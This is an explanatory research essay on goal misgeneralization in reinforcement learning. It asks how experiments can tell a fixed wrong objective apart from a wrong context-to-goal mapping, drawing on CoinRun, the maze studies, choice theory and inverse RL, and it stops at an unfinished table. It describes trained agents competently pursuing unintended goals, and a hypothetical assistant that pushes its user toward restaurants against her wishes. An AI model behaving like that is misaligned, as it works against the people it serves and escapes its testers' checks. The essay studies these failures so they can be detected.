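# Fixed wrong goal or wrong context-to-goal mapping: behavioral experiments that tell them apart

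## Two explanations of one failure

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, through reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to a final one (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

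The training distribution is the set of situations that come up in training, together with how often each one comes up. An out-of-distribution test puts the trained agent in situations drawn from a different distribution. A test can use new situations without being out-of-distribution. In Procgen, a suite of video games that generates its levels from random seeds, researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range, so nearly every test level is new but comes from the same generator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tests like this from tests in which the generator itself has changed. In both kinds of test, the agent gets no further training beforehand.

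CoinRun is a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

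### Losing the goal without losing the skill

The CoinRun result is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The intended goal is the one the designer meant the reward or instruction to produce, here getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues write R for the reward used in training and R′ for the reward the agent appears to optimize in the new environment.

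The reward R was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designer writes down the wrong reward, though one system can have both problems. The CoinRun failure arose because running to the end and going for the coin amounted to the same thing in the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) bases its definition on such coincidences, in which a proxy goal favors much the same behavior as the intended goal during training but different behavior afterward.

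An agent that loses its competence behaves quite differently from one that competently pursues a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Only the second result counts as goal misgeneralization. It is also the worse of the two, since an agent acting at random would have scored higher.

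Langosco and colleagues turn this contrast into a formula. Take a trajectory τ, the record of one episode. Work out how probable τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, averaging over many candidate rewards:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior weight on each reward. Then work out p_dev(τ), the same average over arbitrary policies with no goal behind them. If p_agt exceeds p_dev on average while the test reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a small gridworld the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and broke down when its starting point moved. The authors concede that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over rewards, and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. In practice researchers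 mostly judge competence by eye, or by counting how often the agent dies or gets stuck.

### One wrong goal, or a wrong rule for choosing among goals

Under the fixed-objective hypothesis, one reward function R′, different from R, governs the agent's behavior in every context. Context means everything in the input that could influence which goal the agent pursues, including any explicit instruction. The agent did well in training because, in the training contexts, behavior that scored well under R′ also scored well under R. In CoinRun, R′ might reward reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the agent would then run right whatever the level looked like.

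Under the mapping hypothesis, the agent can pursue several goals and has learned a function g that assigns one of them to each context c. If g*(c) is the goal the designer intended in context c, then g(c) = g*(c) throughout training, but g(c) ≠ g*(c) in some new contexts. For example, a CoinRun agent of this kind would be able to pursue the coin, but might do so only when the coin is beside an end wall, and run right otherwise. Because the coin was always beside an end wall in training, the agent's behavior there would not have shown which goal g assigns to other levels.

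Some evidence suggests that a single set of preferences can describe an agent well outside its training distribution. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one or two target objects, then placed them in mazes containing pairs of objects, many of them new. They fitted a score model, which gives each object a single number and predicts the chance of choosing A over B from the difference between their numbers. For about 90 percent of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A fixed objective would produce this result, and nothing in training required it. But each choice frequency was an average over 100 mazes, so it could hide a rule that picked one object in some mazes and the other in the rest.

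The mapping hypothesis is most natural for an agent that needs a context-to-goal mapping to do its job. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input, and its designers train it to act differently for different goals. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the state specified by g and 0 otherwise. The goal can also be a sentence, with the reward measuring how closely an image of the current state matches the text. Such an agent has to work out its goal from its input, and it can get the goal wrong while still acting skillfully.

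The general model for these cases is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A contextual one is a family of such processes in which a context variable sets the reward, the dynamics or both. In the version Kirk and colleagues use, the context stays the same for a whole episode and can also set the starting state and what the agent observes. Parts of a context can play different roles. In their example of a self-driving car, the destination sets the reward, so the car must be able to observe it. Weather, time of day and road surface change the camera image or how the car handles, but do not change the purpose of the trip.

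A mapping error can arise when the agent treats an irrelevant part of the context as if it determined the reward. Suppose every night-time trip in training ended at the depot. The car might learn to treat darkness as the signal to go there and ignore the address a passenger types in at midnight. Murphy defines the context as hidden, while Kirk and colleagues allow it to be hidden or observed. Under either definition, the agent can only learn a rule based on features of the context that leave some trace in its observations.

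An agent without any goal input can still end up with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this network with the cheese placed elsewhere. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, although it was trained with one reward and no instruction about which to pursue.

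The label "goal misgeneralization" does not settle whether a given system has a fixed wrong goal or a wrong mapping from contexts to goals. Shah and colleagues count behavior in a setting as consistent with a goal if it can pass for competent performance of the corresponding task in that setting. Several goals may fit at once, and the list can change from one setting to the next, so on their account "there is no unique revealed objective". Langosco and colleagues set out to show only that some plausible proxy explains the behavior, although the single symbol R′ in their definition might suggest a fixed objective. They accept that other proxies might explain it too, such as heading for a tall wall, a possibility they went on to test. An R′ elaborate enough to list contexts and reward a different goal in each could imitate any mapping, so the two hypotheses differ only if R′ has to be simpler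 than that.

### Other explanations that a test has to exclude

An agent that pursues the intended goal on some occasions and a wrong one on others may be choosing between them at random. Such an agent, called a goal mixture, has several goals, as the mapping hypothesis requires, but its probability of pursuing each one does not depend on context. To rule out a goal mixture, an experimenter must show that features of the situation predict which goal the agent pursues.

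Mini and colleagues did this for the maze network. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, and predicted the network's choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. On mazes not used for fitting, their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing cheese. This is good evidence against a pure mixture, though the remaining errors could come from some randomness or from unmeasured features.

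It is weaker evidence against a fixed objective, because an agent with one constant reward that valued both cheese and corner would also go for the cheese more often when it took fewer steps to reach. Straight-line distance still predicted the choice after the researchers controlled for path length, and this smaller result is the relevant one. A constant trade-off between rewards and steps would not obviously produce it, since the number of steps depends on the path, but a rule triggered by how near the cheese looks would.

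The agent may instead have the right goal and a mistaken belief about the world. Agents often see only part of their surroundings and have to estimate what they cannot observe directly. Murphy calls this estimate a belief state. A CoinRun agent that wanted the coin, but had learned that coins are found at the right-hand end and failed to recognize one lying elsewhere, would also run right. Langosco and colleagues introduce their own example in nearly these terms, remarking that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. False estimates make such agents favor bad targets, so correcting the estimates reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures.

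One way to test for a mistaken belief is to give the agent evidence that should correct it. The sphere-visiting experiment comes close to such a test. The agent observed its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop trusting its partner, but it kept following the partner anyway. It may still have had a mistaken belief, because the partner had always been right in training and the agent may never have learned to revise its trust after penalties.

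Plain incompetence is the remaining rival explanation, and it can be less obvious than an agent getting stuck. Suppose the experimenter moves the coin onto a ledge that requires a kind of jump the agent never practiced. The agent runs to the end of the level as if pursuing a different goal, when in fact it cannot get the coin. To rule out such cases, Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, a condition missing from Langosco and colleagues' definition. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some brief further training, would make it perform the task well. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the agent can reach each goal it appears to choose between.

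### Why the difference matters in practice

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. If its fixed objective is to fill restaurant tables, a single test before the pandemic, in which Alice preferred to stay at home, would have revealed the fault. If the assistant instead follows Alice's wishes in familiar circumstances and switches to booking restaurants when some feature of the pandemic is present, it would have passed the same test in 2019.

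A wrong mapping is harder to find in advance than a fixed wrong objective. Under a fixed objective, the failure recurs wherever R and R′ would lead to different behavior, and testers who have a guess at R′ can search for those situations. Under a wrong mapping, they also need to know which features of the context the rule depends on. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay constant throughout training without anyone noticing. For example, no major war is going on, clean water is cheap, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Any of these could in principle be part of the rule.

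The two hypotheses also lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter restores a familiar cue, meaning one feature of the context that can be changed separately. Putting the CoinRun coin back at the end of the level restores good results under both hypotheses, because the two goals then coincide again. Telling the hypotheses apart takes a neutral cue, one that doesn't affect which goals the agent can reach, how much effort they take, or how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the test levels have an unfamiliar background as well as a misplaced coin, and the experimenter restores only the background. An agent with a fixed objective still runs right, while an agent whose rule depended on the background goes for the coin. An operator who knew that a system followed such a rule could keep it within familiar conditions for the time being, but this would not protect against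 a fixed wrong objective when the two goals call for different actions.

The two explanations also differ in what a repair must do. If the goal is wrong, the designer needs enough training situations in which R and R′ conflict for the agent to learn to pursue R. If the rule is wrong, the agent can already pursue the intended goal but needs practice in the contexts where it chooses badly. More varied training is the usual remedy for both. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But that result does not show whether the agent acquired a new goal or a better rule for selecting one it already had. The difference affects how far the repair can be trusted, because a corrected goal should carry over to contexts that the new training left out, while a corrected rule may hold only in the contexts the designer added.

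## What behavior can and cannot reveal in principle

Take any agent that follows a context-to-goal mapping g and so pursues the reward R_g(c) in context c. Its behavior also fits a single reward, defined over contexts and states together:

R(c, s) = R_g(c)(s)

An agent that maximized a single reward R(c, s), which depends on both the context c and the state s, would act the same as an agent that maps contexts to goals, even in contexts nobody has tried. For a CoinRun agent that goes for the coin only when the coin is beside an end wall, R(c, s) would be high for touching the coin in those levels and for reaching the right-hand end in all others. If a reward may depend on anything, the fixed-objective and mapping hypotheses make the same predictions, and no experiment can separate them.

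### The same difficulty in choice theory

Choice theory, the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices, has a close counterpart to this problem. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it offers chicken, steak and frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes produces both choices, but two rankings can, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. A single ranking also works if the description of each dish includes the menu it came from, as in R(c, s). A third explanation, which they take from Amartya Sen, is that frog's legs may signal a good kitchen, so the diner expects a better steak. The two choices are therefore consistent with two goals, one goal that takes the menu into account, or one simple goal with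 a changed belief.

Sometimes the elaborate description is right. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a matchmaker who chooses husbands for different women from the same set of men. The choice varies with the woman, but nobody would conclude that the matchmaker's goals keep changing, because matching a man to one woman is a different outcome from matching him to another. The passenger's address has the same role for a self-driving car as the woman does for the matchmaker. What the options are can also depend on the chooser. In a separate essay on revealed preference, Rubinstein and Salant remark that one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object.

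Describing an agent as switching between goals also does not show that it has more than one. Kalai and colleagues compare two people who care about morality and self-interest. Anna does the most moral thing available unless it would leave her too badly off, in which case she does whatever benefits her most. Ben does the most moral thing available if it meets a fixed standard of morality, and otherwise does whatever benefits him most. Both seem to switch goals, but a single ranking reproduces all of Ben's choices. It places every act that meets the standard above every act that falls short, and orders the first group by morality and the second by benefit. Anna's choices generally need two rankings, because which of two acts she ranks higher can depend on what else is available.

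### Two restrictions that restore the difference

One remedy is to forbid the fixed objective from depending on a neutral cue. If contexts c and c′ differ only in such a cue, a fixed objective must satisfy R(c, s) = R(c′, s) for every state s. For instance, the reward in CoinRun may depend on the position of the coin but not on the background color of the level.

Salant and Rubinstein build their theory on nearly the same idea. They define a frame as something the chooser can observe, such as the order of names on a ballot, that affects the choice but has no bearing on which option is best. They write c(A, f) for the option chosen from set A under frame f, where c stands for the choice, not the context. In a Salient Consideration function, each frame f has its own ranking, and the chooser takes the best option by that ranking. This is the mapping hypothesis in another notation, and the fixed-objective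 hypothesis is the special case in which every frame has the same ranking. However, their frames include more than neutral cues. They count a deadline as a frame, although a short deadline can make an option unavailable.

A defender of the single reward could reject the restriction and say that the agent values coins on a blue background but not on a green one. The disagreement is then mostly about words, and anyone running the system still faces all the practical consequences of a wrong mapping.

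The restriction is useful only if the experimenter records the cue. Salant and Rubinstein prove that when an observer cannot see the frames, a chooser who responds to frames is indistinguishable from one whose choices are indeterminate. In one of their examples, a consumer picks the product with the highest score, calculated by multiplying its appeal by its number of advertisements. An observer who ignores the advertising sees every product chosen from every set at one time or another, and learns nothing. Similarly, if an agent goes for the coin in 60 percent of test levels, that rate is equally consistent with a mixture of goals and with a strict rule based on a feature present in 60 percent of the levels.

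The other remedy is to prefer the simpler explanation, by a measure stated in advance. Kalai and colleagues count the smallest number of rankings that reproduces all of someone's choices. If one ranking is enough, the person is rational in the ordinary sense. N − 1 rankings can reproduce any pattern of choices among N options. The proof starts with an option b that the person does not choose from the full set and, for every other option a, uses a ranking that puts a first and b second. If the person chooses a from some set, a's own ranking explains it. If the person chooses b, the set must lack some option x, and x's ranking puts b above everything else in the set. Kalai and colleagues also show that as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. It is therefore a substantial finding if two goals account for an agent's choices among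 twenty objects, whereas nineteen goals could account for any pattern of choices.

With only two options, N − 1 is 1, so one ranking fits whatever the agent does. Many experiments on trained agents offer just two candidate goals. The choices within one context cannot conflict in these experiments, so evidence for a mapping has to come from comparing contexts.

Kalai and colleagues call their own measure crude because it counts the rankings but leaves out the rule for choosing among them. "Use the second ranking when frog's legs are on the menu" is a short rule, but it gets the same score as an arbitrary list of menus that call for the second ranking. The measure can also make a simple procedure look complicated. If someone always takes the second-largest of N slices of cake, explaining their choices takes log₂ N rankings, or four for sixteen slices. If a voter always picks the middle of N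 candidates on the left-right axis, it takes close to N rankings when N is large.

A better measure of complexity would count the rule that maps contexts to goals as well as the goals themselves, and would give the clauses in R(c, s) the same weight. Rewriting a mapping as one reward would then not make it simpler. The prior η in Langosco and colleagues' formula can serve as such a measure, because the weight of a reward after observing a trajectory τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). If η falls as a reward acquires more clauses, a reward that depends on context has to predict τ better to get the same weight as a reward with fewer clauses.

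*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) presents the main challenge to this reply. Behavior is the joint product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. An agent that maximizes R and an agent that perfectly minimizes −R do the same things everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a policy does not determine a unique planner and reward, and that observing it in more environments does not help. They also argue that a reasonable preference for simplicity does not rule out all the false pairs, including some that would lead to very bad outcomes if someone acted on them. On their view, an observer needs assumptions that cannot be derived from the behavior.

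Their subject is human preferences, and human planning departs from rationality in unknown ways. An experimenter with a trained agent is somewhat better placed and can check, for example, whether the agent gets the coin when nothing else is on offer. But treating that check as a test of skill assumes that the agent wants the coin in that situation. So the conclusion that a system has a wrong mapping always depends on an assumption about how competently the system pursues whatever it pursues.

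### A model of choices between two goals

A simple score model makes the two hypotheses precise enough to compare. Let v(A) be the value the agent places on goal A, d(A) the number of steps to reach it, and k the cost of a step. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = σ( v(A) − v(B) − k(d(A) − d(B)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Under a fixed objective, v(A) and v(B) are the same in every context. Under a mapping they become v(A, c) and v(B, c), and at least one of them varies with c. Brown and Young's scores for maze objects belong to this family of models.

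Suppose v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and k = 0.1. The agent chooses A about 88 percent of the time when both goals are equally far away, 50 percent when A is 20 steps farther than B, and 12 percent when A is 40 steps farther. An observer who saw only the first and last figures and didn't measure distances might report that the agent had switched goals, even though v never changed.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the point with an agent in a grid of squares whose walls the experimenter can move. The agent heads for square x from wherever it starts. In a rearranged maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and another square, y, is at most 4, it goes to y. One constant reward explains both choices, with x worth more than y and distant rewards worth less than near ones. The reversal also helps to measure that reward. Amin and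 Singh's simulated agents multiply a reward by 0.8 for each step of delay, so seven extra steps cut it to about a fifth. An agent with that discount rate that prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11 must therefore value x less than about five times as much as y.

A change in the agent's beliefs can also look like a change in its goal. Suppose the agent values A at p(A, c)·v(A) instead of v(A), where p(A, c) is its own estimate of its chance of obtaining A in context c. Suppose also that v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2, the distances are equal, and the agent is sure of getting B. If a cue lowers its estimate for A from 1 to one quarter, the chance that it chooses A drops from 88 percent to 27 percent. A mapping that lowered v(A) from 4 to 1 would produce the same drop. The choices depend on p and v only through their product, so they cannot show which of the two changed.

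This leaves a gap in the definition of a neutral cue. An agent may have learned to use a cue to predict success even if the cue has no effect on the chance of success in the test. If every dark level in training had a coin behind a locked door, an agent with a constant desire for coins could reasonably ignore them in the dark, and would keep ignoring them in dark test levels where the door is open. An experimenter needs to confirm that the cue was uninformative in training as well as in the test, or give the agent enough experience to learn that the cue no longer predicts success.

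Limited attention can also reverse an agent's choice between two goals without changing what it wants. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, the chooser has one fixed preference but considers only the n most noticeable options, so a cue that changes n can change the choice. Adding a third option can expose this. Suppose an agent notices only two objects at a time. It notices a key most readily, then a coin, then a gem, but it prefers the gem to the coin and the coin to the key. When all three are present, it notices the key and the coin and takes the coin. Without the key, it notices the coin and the gem and takes the gem. Under a context-to-goal mapping, one ranking applies throughout a given context, so removing the key, which the agent was not going to take, should not change its choice.

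The score model also shows how to rule out two simpler explanations for a cue's effect on choice. The cue might change the penalty per step, k, as when darkness makes the agent move more cautiously. This affects the choice only when the goals are at different distances, so the experimenter should place them equally far from the agent. The cue might also make the agent's choices noisier. At equal distances, the log-odds of choosing A are β(v(A) − v(B)), where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in score. More noise means a lower β, which moves the probability of choosing A toward 50 percent but never past it. Added noise could therefore explain a fall from 88 to 60 percent, but not one from 88 to 27 percent.

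The logistic form is an assumption about noise. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyze a general version, in which the probability of preferring trajectory ζ₂ to ζ₁ is

exp(βG(ζ₂)) / ( exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂)) )

with G the total reward along a trajectory. Setting G = v − kd and β = 1 gives the score model. They point out that noisy choices of this form contain more information than noiseless ones. The frequency with which an agent errs shows how far apart two options are, whereas an agent that never errs reveals only their order. But this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Fitted values of v should carry less weight than a reversal of preference at equal distance, which does not need the logistic curve at all. With an agent that never errs,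 the experimenter can still lengthen the path to A until the agent switches to B. In the example above the switch comes at 20 extra steps, which is (v(A) − v(B))/k, and under a fixed objective it should come at the same place whatever the neutral cue.

### Recovering one reward from several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates which reward function best explains observed behavior. Many rewards usually fit equally well, and Amin and Singh separate two reasons for this. Representational unidentifiability comes from different ways of writing down the same incentives. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. Amin and Singh also include in this category a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action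 optimal and therefore fits any behavior. Experimental unidentifiability comes from observing too little. Two rewards may make the same actions optimal in the observed environment but different actions optimal in others. In the grid example, seeing the agent walk to x does not show whether y is worth anything.

More experiments can remove experimental unidentifiability but not representational unidentifiability, which is harmless because it never affects behavior. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities between states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states and discarding the losers. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting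 α until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test many states in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε.

Moving walls is less powerful, but still useful. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the best estimate from any single environment was off by more than 5 for at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to overcome unidentifiability, and aims to generalize to new tasks, not just mimic behavior in the environments already seen.

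All of these methods assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment, which is the fixed-objective hypothesis. In Amin and Singh's setting, the data can never contradict this hypothesis outright, because a constant reward is consistent with any behavior, so the observer has to exclude constant rewards by assumption.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) models an agent whose behavior can contradict a proposed reward. The agent receives a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its actions random. It therefore takes every action with nonzero probability and better actions more often, following a formula that reduces to the logistic function when there are two actions. A constant reward would make this agent choose all actions equally often, so a constant reward no longer explains every possible behavior.

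A single environment still settles little. For any observed policy π and any function v over states, Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward f produces π as the best policy and v as the value of each state:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here γ discounts later rewards and T gives the probability of moving to state s′. Since v is arbitrary, each choice of v gives a different reward that fits the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers, so 10 remain free. This ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy alone does not separate the two.

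If the observer watches the agent in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount rates, the same f has to satisfy the formula in both. In the example, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, a common reward either does not exist or is unique up to an added constant. For two unrelated policies, it will usually not exist, so behavior in the two environments can rule out a fixed objective.

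Their theorem defines "enough" exactly, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes what goes wrong when that condition isn't met. Reward shaping adds a bonus for moving between states without changing the best policy. If shaping with a different bonus in each environment turns the original reward into the same new reward, the original and new rewards both fit all the behavior in both environments. Cao and colleagues also warn that with real data, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the equations are close to redundant. An apparent contradiction might then be only sampling error.

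### What no amount of behavior can settle

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains unknown about an agent's reward function even with unlimited data from one environment. If the agent chooses actions with logistic noise, its recorded trajectories leave the reward function undetermined in three ways. The most important for goal misgeneralization is that events that cannot occur in the environment could have any reward. In the CoinRun training levels, touching a coin in the middle of a level is one such event. If the agent always acts optimally, the data also provide little information about states it could have visited but did not.

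Rewards that differ only by potential shaping can also produce the same behavior. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Along a path these additions cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so they do not affect which path is best. An agent that gets a bonus for each step toward the corner, and loses the same amount for each step away, can behave exactly like one rewarded only for arriving.

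The last freedom applies when the reward depends on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge 90 percent of the time and ends in a pit 10 percent of the time. A reward of 1 for the ledge and 0 for the pit gives the jump an expected reward of 0.9. So does a reward of 0 for the ledge and 9 for the pit. The agent's behavior in this environment cannot distinguish the two. If the ground becomes slippery and half the jumps fail, the expected rewards become 0.5 and 4.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of expected rewards where the dynamics change, some reward fits perfectly in the old environment and produces those expected rewards in the new one.

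A fair test of whether an agent changed goals between training and test levels has to look for one reward that fits its behavior in both. If a researcher fits a reward to the training levels alone and it mispredicts the agent's behavior in the test levels, this shows only that the researcher chose the wrong reward from the many that fit the training behavior.

The rewriting objection also limits Cao and colleagues' test, which assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions. If rewards can also depend on outcomes, and the dynamics differ for every action, then some single reward fits any two policies in their model. The change in dynamics distinguishes the contexts, as c does in R(c, s), so the objection applies again. A neutral cue avoids this problem because it does not change the dynamics. In their model, a reward has only one optimal policy for a given set of transition probabilities,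 discount rate and λ. If two contexts share all three, and the agent's beliefs and competence are also the same in both, any real difference in behavior between the contexts counts against a fixed objective.

### Predictions for the four designs

Four experimental designs apply these results. A graded sweep moves one context feature through several levels and records which goal the agent chooses at each. A cue intervention changes one cue, holds the rest of the situation fixed, and compares the agent's behavior with and without the change. A forced conflict makes two candidate goals incompatible, so the agent must favor one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) compares how well one reward and several rewards explain the agent's behavior, including its behavior over whole trajectories. The predictions below assume that the cue in a cue intervention is neutral and that both goals in a forced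 conflict are equally hard to reach.

| Explanation | Graded sweep | Cue intervention | Forced conflict | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | Choices shift with cost or chance of success, and stay level when the feature is neutral | No difference within the pair | The same goal wins in every context | One reward fits all contexts together about as well as separate rewards do |
| Wrong mapping | Choices shift with any feature the rule uses, even a neutral one | The choice changes if the rule uses the cue | The winner depends on the context | Separate rewards for different contexts predict new behavior better than one reward |
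| Goal mixture | Each goal keeps the same share at every level | No difference beyond chance, with both goals appearing in each version | Each goal wins a steady share of trials in every context | Several rewards fit better than one, but context does not predict which applies |
| Mistaken belief | Choices shift with features the agent treats as evidence about the goals | The choice may change, but the effect fades once the agent learns that the cue means nothing | The agent favors the goal it expects to obtain, and switches when it learns the truth | One reward fits if the model includes the agent's beliefs, and may fail to fit if it does not |
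| Incompetence | Success falls as a goal becomes harder to reach, even when it is the only goal present | The cue may impair performance, including in trials with only one goal | The agent fails to reach the losing goal even when it is the only one present | Rewards fit poorly, or one fits once the model allows for what the agent cannot do |

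## Changing context features by degrees

An experimenter can vary one context feature in steps and plot the share of trials in which the agent goes to goal A at each step. In CoinRun, the experimenter could turn the background from blue to green in ten steps or move the coin away from the end wall one square at a time. Moving the coin can also change how far the agent has to travel to reach it, whereas changing the background does not.

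### Reading the curve

For a neutral feature, a flat curve fits a fixed objective, a goal mixture, or a wrong mapping whose rule depends on some other feature. A curve can also look flat because one goal's value is so much higher that the feature's effect is too small to see. In the score model, which turns the difference in value between two goals into a probability of choosing one of them, adding 2 to the value of A raises an indifferent agent's probability of choosing A from 50 to 88 percent. If A was already ahead by 4, the same addition raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. An experimenter testing a neutral feature should therefore first adjust the distances until the agent chooses each goal about half the time.

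An abrupt change in behavior at some threshold of a neutral feature suggests that the agent follows a rule, such as "go for the coin if the end wall is less than five squares away". But if the feature makes a goal harder or easier to reach, an agent with a fixed objective will also change its behavior abruptly, provided it rarely errs.

A gradual slope may come from noise in each choice or from averaging over abrupt switches at different points. Suppose an agent switches from a coin to a gem at 2 extra steps in one maze, at 4 in another, and so on up to 20 in a tenth. Averaged over the ten mazes, its preference for the coin falls by 10 percentage points for every two extra steps, even though the switch is abrupt in every maze. Running each maze several times at each level and plotting the mazes separately would reveal the abrupt switches.

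Whether the feature is neutral matters more than the shape of the curve. At each level of the feature, the experimenter also needs trials with only one goal present, because pushing the feature far beyond its training range may simply make the agent incompetent.

### Sweeps over training data

The best-known sweeps on goal misgeneralization vary the training data and keep the test the same, so each point on the curve is a different network or an average over several. These sweeps can show that training data affects behavior, but only a sweep of context features at test time on a single network can trace that network's mapping from contexts to goals.

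Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. With just 2 percent of such levels in training, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. The researchers separately counted how often the agents died or got stuck, so they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

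The researchers also made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent that ignored it would touch it by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the coin less often than this baseline, so it seems to have been slightly attracted to the coin. This is consistent with a fixed objective that gives a small reward for coins and a large one for reaching the end. It is also consistent with a mapping that makes the agent pursue the coin in a minority of levels that resemble the training levels in some respect.

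The attraction may not be a general property of agents trained this way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that they collected coins only by bumping into them. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues used agents with a memory, trained them with a different learning algorithm, and kept the best-performing version from each training run, so each result could be right for the agents tested.

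Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could appear in both training and testing. In each, it appeared anywhere between a chosen point and the right-hand end of the level, and the test range could be wider or narrower than the training range. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level also found coins placed anywhere in the level. This much generalization from a small change does not fit the rule "pursue the coin only within the familiar range". It fits an agent that learned to pursue coins, or one whose context-to-goal mapping the small change had already corrected. Longer training episodes had a similar effect in Monster Gridworld, another of their games.

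The networks in the maze experiment needed much more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese in a square region at the top-right corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. At size 1 the cheese was always in the same place, and the network learned to go there and ignore cheese elsewhere. As the region grew, the networks did better on mazes with the cheese in a random place, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the reward when the region was larger.

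In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the sweep covers much smaller shares. The researchers call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible by the proxy goal and still do badly by the intended one. They varied the share of these levels in training, α, from one in 100,000 to one in 10, with 0 and 1 as comparison points. The tests used distinguishing levels throughout. There were three environments:

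| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
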